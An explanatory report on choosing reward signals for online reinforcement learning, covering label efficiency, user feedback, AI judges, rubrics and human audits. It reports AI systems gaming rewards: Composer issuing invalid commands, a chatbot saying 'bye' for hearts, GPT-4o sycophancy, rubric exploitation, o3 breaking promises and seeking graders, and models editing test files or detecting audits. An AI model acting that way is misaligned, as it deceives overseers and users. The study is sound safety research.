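
Earlier online methods had collapsed partway through training, and the DeepMind team also had to prevent this. Its training signal is the predicted probability that an answer wins, minus 0.5, so an answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented the collapse. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15.

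With all these changes, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of 200,000 offline labels. Online collection without the uncertainty estimates did much better than offline, but not as well as the full method. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both the choice of pairs and fresher answers.

The experiment simulated human raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The model scored both answers, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew a choice at random using that probability. These choices arrived without delay and followed the same formula that the trained reward models assume, which real raters follow only roughly. The simulator also judged the final policies, so the saving might be smaller with real people.

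The paper's larger claim, a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves to predict that a million labels with the new method would match a billion offline labels. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number of labels the team tested.

The periodic version used rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels it was still in its first round, comparing answers from the starting policy, so it had no fresh labels yet. The experiment therefore doesn't show how rounds of 2,000 labels would have performed. Shorter rounds generally help, according to the paper, but they take more computation because each round retrains both models from their starting points. Over seven rounds, the reward models would process 716,800 labels, four times the number collected.

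### Why the choice of pairs matters

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that even an online method can waste labels by comparing the wrong answers. Suppose a learner doesn't know how answers A and B compare with C, which is the best. One existing method favours A and B because it is uncertain about them, then compares them with each other. That comparison gives no information about C, so the method can keep missing it for an exponentially long time.

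Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. Their proof covers a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past labels to identify uncertain answers and gives them a bonus, which improved results per label on several benchmarks.

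### What 20,000 online labels would ask of people

Dividing 20,000 labels into batches of 64 gives about 313 batches. The policy can't generate the next batch until the labels for the current one come back, so the total waiting time depends much more on the turnaround time per batch than on the amount of labeling work.

| Schedule | Turnaround | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 313 batches, 64 raters on call | 37 seconds | 3.2 hours |
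| 313 batches | 1 hour | 13 days |
| 313 batches | 1 day | 313 days |
| 8 rounds of up to 25,600 labels | 1 week | 8 weeks |

Producing 20,000 labels takes only about 206 hours of work in total. At that rate, the same 64 raters could finish a round of 25,600 in just over four hours each, and they wouldn't all have to work at the same time. If the labels were delivered weekly, the rest of the week could be used to check them. Eight rounds would use all 200,000 training prompts.

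The 3.2-hour figure holds only if every rater finishes in 37 seconds, but each batch has to wait for the slowest rater. If that rater takes two minutes and the models take another two, 313 batches take 21 hours. Keeping 64 people on call for that long at $21 an hour each costs $28,000, compared with $6,000 for 20,000 labels at AlpacaEval's $0.30 each. Buying 200,000 offline labels would cost $60,000. If the tenfold saving in labels holds with real people, online collection would be cheaper even with raters idle most of the time.

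The saving would be much larger with experts. If each comparison by a programmer costs $40, 20,000 labels cost $800,000 and 200,000 cost $8 million. With 64 programmers each taking half an hour per comparison, collecting the 20,000 labels in 313 batches would take 157 hours, or about 20 working days.

A developer can also continue training while waiting for some labels. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with raters, or about 16 of DeepMind's batches, and paused training only when too few labels had come back. They also collected three quarters of the labels due during training in its first half. If raters returned 1,000 labels a day, a run could collect 20,000 in 20 days instead of 313. Late labels can still train a reward model, but DeepMind didn't test how much of the saving would remain with such a delay.

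### Accepted suggestions: Cursor Tab

Product users can provide judgements much faster than a contracted workforce because they are already reading the current model's answers. For example, the code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key or reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor uses these decisions directly as rewards, without a reward model.

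In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day, each with about 25 to 33 million requests. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but the volume of feedback is still far more than paid raters could give. Cursor releases each version to users before the next update because the training method needs data from the policy it is about to change.

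The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would accept almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

Recording a decision quickly can introduce errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this approach that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spent 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, the system would record a rejection, which could teach the model to avoid long suggestions.

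GitHub chose an AI judge for a similar feature in its Copilot assistant. A large reasoning model grades the suggested edits against written criteria, so training can use unlabelled code samples. The developers regularly examine the model's output and update the criteria.

Cursor has also applied its method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours, including tests before each release. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The feedback was noisy enough to need large batches.

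Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

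### Comparison choices and careless users

Chatbots can also ask users to choose between two answers, as ChatGPT sometimes does. Users know what they wanted from their own question, but some click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect these users by taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Their formula is:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (p − 0.5)

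Here p is how often a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If p is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62% and a completely inattentive user 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices, and the developer drops the users with the lowest estimates.

Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. Real users may be careless in other ways, such as always clicking the first answer. The method could also remove people with unusual tastes, since someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter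 answers looks inattentive.

The method also conflicts with the aim of collecting fresh labels. Two recent versions of one policy would both give up-to-date answers, but would often be too similar to show which users are paying attention. When the two models were equally good, filtering didn't improve the win rate. If attentive users preferred the newer version 55% of the time, it would take about 1,150 choices per user to separate them from careless users as reliably as 50 choices do at a 74% preference rate.

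### Ratings and the pull towards pleasing users

Most users never rate an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart reactions from Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, the 100,000 hearts in their training set correspond to about 100 million messages. The reactions were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat. The training data counted messages without a heart as negative examples, although a missing heart is weak evidence about quality. As a result, the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

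The reward model still predicted reactions well. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions. Han and colleagues then trained two policies with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with a policy trained without it.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
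|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The policies had learned to say goodbye because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still talking. The 9.7% gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%, even with a million prompts per version, because hearts are rare.

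OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and newer data may also have contributed.

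The update passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But those tests partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that the model was sycophantic, and OpenAI changed its instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and attributes the mistake to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

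More thumbs-up ratings would not have corrected the bias towards flattery. Code offers a better check because a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds the mistake later and removes it. Cursor can measure whether an edit stays in the code, but that takes longer than recording a key press. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from individual answers.

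## Choosing a reward signal for online reinforcement learning

### Why a machine has to score most answers

Put together, the figures on throughput and delay give a short argument:

1. An online run needs hundreds of thousands of scores, and a large one needs millions.
2. A score is useful only if it arrives within a few training steps.
3. Contracted raters cannot deliver that many scores that quickly.
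4. A machine therefore has to score most of the answers. Human judgement has to come in elsewhere, through the labels that train a reward model, the written criteria that an AI judge applies, or audits of the results.

Methods that need fewer labels still need scores. The most efficient method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* needed fewer than 20,000 choices, but its reward model scored about 640,000 answers. The DeepMind team also tried updating the policy from the choices alone, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method with a reward model.

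A lower learning rate or a correction for staleness lets a run use somewhat older scores, which extends the deadline slightly. Labels used to train a reward model can arrive even later.

Human raters can keep up if the batches are small enough, as when 64 people are on call to judge batches of 64 answers. But at 37 seconds per judgement, the same 64 people would need 79 minutes for a step with 8,192 answers, and almost eight weeks of round-the-clock work for a thousand such steps.

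The argument applies only to contracted raters, not to product users. Cursor, for example, gets enough reactions from programmers to train its Tab model on them directly. But few products have that much traffic, and few answers get feedback within seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot for a business plan may not find out for months whether the plan was any good.

### What 8.2 million scores cost

The largest run in the earlier comparison needed 8.2 million scores over 1,000 steps. At AlpacaEval's prices, they would cost:

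| Who judges the answers | Price per score | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | $0.0004 | $3,300 |
| GPT-4 | $0.0136 | $111,000 |
| Crowdworkers | $0.30 | $2.5 million |

These prices are for comparing two answers, so they apply to a run that compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first. Scoring answers one at a time takes less reading and should cost somewhat less. At late-2026 prices, a flagship model giving one short judgement per answer would cost about $74,000. If it wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning each time, it would cost $1.4 million, more than half of what crowdworkers would charge.

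The alternative is to label 100,000 pairs once and train a reward model on them. The labels would cost $30,000 from crowdworkers, $1,360 from GPT-4 or $40 from Llama 3 70B. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that takes 0.015 seconds per answer could then score the whole run in 34 hours on two processors, for about $200 at $3 per processor-hour. Human judgement would cost about $30,000, plus the cost of training the reward model, instead of $2.5 million.

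Which option is cheaper depends on the length of the run. The crowdworkers' 100,000 labels cost $30,000, as much as 2.2 million direct scores from GPT-4. For a run that needs only 205,000 scores, GPT-4 would cost about $2,800, so buying the labels would make sense only if they led to a better policy or if several runs shared them.

At $40 per comparison, 100,000 labels from expert programmers would cost $4 million, so a developer would have to buy far fewer or use the experts' time in another way.

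### Five reward signals compared

The costs below are for one step with 8,192 answers. For each of the two reward models, they include the cost of 100,000 labels, spread over 1,000 steps. Crowdworkers provided the labels for one model and GPT-4 provided them for the other.

| Reward signal | Cost per step | Latency | Main type of error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from human labels | $30 | Seconds to two minutes | Goes out of date; repeats raters' shared mistakes | Tone and taste, in long runs |
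| Reward model from AI labels | $1.60 | Seconds to two minutes | Goes out of date; repeats the judge's biases | Long runs on a small budget |
| Direct AI reward | $3–$111, or $1,400 with long reasoning | Seconds to many minutes | The judge's own biases, which the policy can exploit | Qualities that a prompt can describe |
| Programmatic check | Almost nothing for matching an answer; up to $246 for running tests | Under a second to minutes | Misses whatever it doesn't test | Mathematics and code |
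| User behaviour | No wages, but needs a busy product | About 2–5 hours per update | Favours what pleases users immediately | Short suggestions that users accept or reject |

The $246 is based on the assumption that each answer needs its own container at $0.03. Cost alone rarely rules out a programmatic check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out the usual obstacle, which is that such checks need a correct result to compare the answer with, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't have one.

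One of the two reward models costs about 19 times as much as the other, so it matters a lot whether human labels produce a better policy.

### Policies trained on human and AI labels

In an early direct test, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. People then ranked the policies' answers, without ties, in the summary and helpfulness tasks, and marked each answer in the harmlessness task as harmless or harmful.

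| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The policies trained on human and AI labels showed no statistically significant difference on summaries or helpfulness, but the policy trained on AI labels had a significant lead on harmlessness. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, labelling the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,200 with AI.

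Part of the improvement over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. Both trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels. The correction slightly widened the gap in harmlessness, to 91% with AI labels and 78% with human labels.

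The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels. On held-out summary pairs, it matched people's choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the other. For helpfulness, the gap was eight points. Since the trained policies did about equally well, a developer who chose the more accurate reward model would have paid twelve times as much for labels without a measurable benefit. But the policies were small and the tasks fairly simple. The same gap in accuracy might matter more on tasks where only an expert can see what is wrong with an answer.

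Training a reward model on both human and AI labels did not improve summaries. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations, such as training with AI labels first and then asking people to compare the improved policy's answers. Later projects such as RLTHF did benefit from using both sources, but they had people label the pairs that the AI had probably got wrong instead of pooling all the labels.

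### Direct AI reward

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. Their direct AI reward takes four steps:

1. A prompt asks the judge to rate one answer from 1 to 10. For summaries, 1 means awful and 10 means perfect.
2. The code reads the probability that the judge assigns to each of the ten scores, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results.
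4. It rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. This is the reward.

For example, a judge might give a summary a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. The weighted score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1, which a linear rescaling turns into a reward of 0.36. If another summary gets 40% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 10% for an 8, its score is 6.7 and its reward is 0.27. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so a judge that wrote down only a number would probably give both summaries a 7. The weighted score keeps the difference between them, which training needs in order to favor the first summary over the second.

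Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge to save on computing. Training made eight passes over about 117,000 posts, so at one summary per post on each pass, the judge had to score about 935,000 summaries. They compared the policy trained directly on these scores with one trained using a reward model that had learned from the same judge's preference labels. People preferred the direct-reward policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Against the starting model, the direct-reward policy won 74% of comparisons and the reward-model policy won 68%.

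Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. A reward model trained on the judge's labels may lose some of what the judge could detect, and it goes out of date as the policy changes. A third possibility is that the judge was better at scoring single summaries than at comparing two. This small model's comparisons often depended on the order of the summaries, which can't affect the score when it sees only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 60% came from removing the reward model.

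On helpfulness, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, yet the policy trained with direct AI reward won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy. This suggests that a model can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can produce one.

He et al. (2026) used a simpler version, in which a judge with 72 billion parameters writes a short assessment and code extracts a whole-number score. A policy trained on these scores with GRPO beat the starting model 85.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods that learned online from the judge's choices between two answers reached 83.1% to 84.6%, so the form of the judgement made little difference here. The training method had a larger effect, since with the same scores PPO reached 78.8% and the paper's new method reached 92.4%.

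The results of He and colleagues also show that a policy can exploit even an up-to-date judge. When they removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the helpfulness policy wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never ended.

### Rubrics as rewards

A judge asked to score an answer from 1 to 10 has to decide what makes an answer good. Since 2025, many developers have instead given the judge a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an early version, in which an AI judge checks every new answer against the rubric and GRPO trains the policy on the result.

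Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward like this:

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 3 for not recommending a drug dose without knowing the patient's age. An answer that advises emergency care and recommends no dose, but doesn't ask about duration, scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

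Rubrics make better use of an expert's time than preference labels do. A doctor's preference label covers only the two answers compared, while a criterion the doctor writes for a question applies to every answer the policy gives to it, including those from much later in training.

Rubrics can also work alongside programmatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used checks for problems with a known answer and rubrics for open questions. The project got better results with both than with either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that a check on the final answer would accept.

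Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested how easily a policy can exploit a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the training judge's decisions but did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

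| Run | Share rejected early in training | Share rejected later |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medical | 39% | 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong judge, medical | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward kept rising long after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

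Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied what it required without stating it, or only mentioned the right general topic. In the chest pain example, a careless judge might accept "chest pain can be serious" as advice to seek emergency care.

A better judge did not fix the problem with the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 points for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

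The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something. It is easier to list facts that a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can be wrong or tedious. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they ran each setup only once. The panel also consisted of models, though they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

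The same study describes a sign of stalled training that can be measured without the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the code calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. If training works, the policy becomes more likely to write such answers without the rubric, so the gap between the two probabilities narrows. When the gap stops narrowing, the policy has probably stopped improving. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

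Using several judges can also reduce errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the reward and includes their disagreement in the training signal. This should help with errors that only one judge makes, but similar models often make the same mistake.

Judges that reason at length are practical in smaller runs. NVIDIA used one to make 2,048 comparisons per step when training Nemotron 3 Nano. At the flagship price above, those comparisons would cost about $340 a step, or $34,000 for a hundred steps, which is one reason NVIDIA and others run their own judges. But even a judge that reasons carefully will reward padding if its rubric does.

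### When the policy learns to please its grader

A policy that exploits a rubric may just have picked up habits that score well, but a capable model can also infer that it is being graded and try to produce whatever the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the latter reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model trying to get a high score behaves the same as one trying to do the task well.

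The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed.
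2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, so the copies had no example of a model's behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the work without it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

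The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on its estimate of the grader's preferences. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model keeps its promises.

Programmatic checks carry the same risk. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. The researchers measured how far a neutral choice of coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

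The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it doesn't show how the released model behaves. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, since working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any task.

### What human audits can detect

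In an audit, people judge a sample of the current policy's answers, and their judgements don't feed into the reward. An audit can therefore show whether the reward still tracks what people want.

The most useful design has people compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version. If the reward has risen but people prefer the older answers, the policy is exploiting the reward. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points. That many comparisons would cost $120 from crowdworkers, at $0.30 per comparison, or $16,000 from programmers, at $40 per comparison.

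Auditors should give an overall preference without seeing the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, judges using the rubric would have approved a policy that they considered worse without it.

Some tricks are easy to see in a model's output. The summarization policies that Lee and colleagues trained often added stray full stops or spaces at the end, possibly because the reward model scored them higher. A few lines of code removed these extra characters. Other tricks are visible only in the record of an agent's actions. In tests of reward-seeking, the o3 versions searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts, which someone reading only the final answer would miss.

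The chance of catching a fault depends on how common it is. If it affects a share q of answers, a random sample of n answers contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including a fault that affects 2% of answers, but only an 18% chance for one that affects 0.1%. The chance of catching the fault is lower still if auditors sometimes fail to recognise it.

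Audits are weakest against reward-seeking because a model that recognises the audit as a test may give the auditors what they want, just as it does with the grader. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Reading the model's written reasoning does not always help. They cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader even though nothing it wrote mentioned one.

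### A coding agent with tests

Suppose a company wants to train an agent that fixes bugs, and every bug comes with a test suite. If the run has 200 steps, with 128 bugs per step and eight attempts at each bug, the agent makes about 205,000 attempts. Running the tests in containers at $0.03 per attempt costs about $6,100. Programmers would charge $8.2 million to judge the same attempts.

Tests should therefore supply the main reward, with the test files stored where the agent can't change them. The company should also keep a second set of tests that never affects the reward. If the pass rate on the reward tests keeps rising while the rate on the second set stalls, the agent is learning to pass the reward tests without fixing the bugs.

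Tests don't measure whether code is readable, so the company might add an AI judge with a short rubric. The company could score failed attempts 0 and successful ones 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for quality, so that code that doesn't work never outscores code that does, however elegant it is.

With GRPO, however, the small weight on quality can have a large effect. If all eight attempts pass, and the judge's marks put four rewards at 0.98 and four at 0.96, the average is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had passed and half had failed. On easy bugs, where all the attempts pass, the judge's marks would then determine the training updates. If the company leaves out the division, the advantages are only +0.01 and −0.01, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 when half the attempts fail and a pass is worth 1.

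People apply their judgement through the tests, the rubric and the audits. Every 50 steps, a programmer could audit 50 successful attempts, including the record of what the agent did, for about $2,000. If the agent cheats in 5% of its successes, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one instance of cheating. At 1%, the chance is only 40%, so automatic alerts when the agent tries to open or edit test files would also be useful.

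### A writing assistant without tests

Now suppose the company uses a run of the same size to train an assistant that drafts letters and emails. Code can check a few things, such as whether a draft stays under the user's 200-word limit, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere.

The choice of reward signal here depends on whether the judge prefers the letters that users would prefer, rather than on cost. Short judgements from a flagship model would cost about $1,900 for the whole run, and 20,000 comparisons from crowdworkers would cost $6,000.

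The company can test this before it starts by collecting human labels on 900 pairs of letters from its own model, for $270, and having the judge label the same pairs. A second rater also labels some of them. If the judge agrees with a rater about as often as another rater does, and doesn't favour long letters more than people do, direct AI reward is a sensible first choice. It doesn't need a reward model, which could go out of date, and Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback did as well as human feedback on similar tasks. The rubric should give substantial weight to faults such as padding, invented details and flattery, and the run should keep the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

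If the judge fails the test, the company should buy the 20,000 human labels and train a reward model on them. Collecting the labels in four weekly rounds of 5,000, each using letters generated by the latest policy, would keep the reward model reasonably current.

Thumbs-up ratings from users are better kept out of the reward, given that GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update that used them as a reward signal. The company can still use the ratings to find letters to audit, such as those where a user gave the draft a thumbs-up but then rewrote most of it.

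With either reward, people should compare letters from the current policy with letters from the previous version every 50 steps. Four audits of 400 pairs cost $480. If people prefer the older letters, the company should return to the last version they preferred, find out what the newer letters had in common, and correct the rubric or label more pairs of that kind before continuing.
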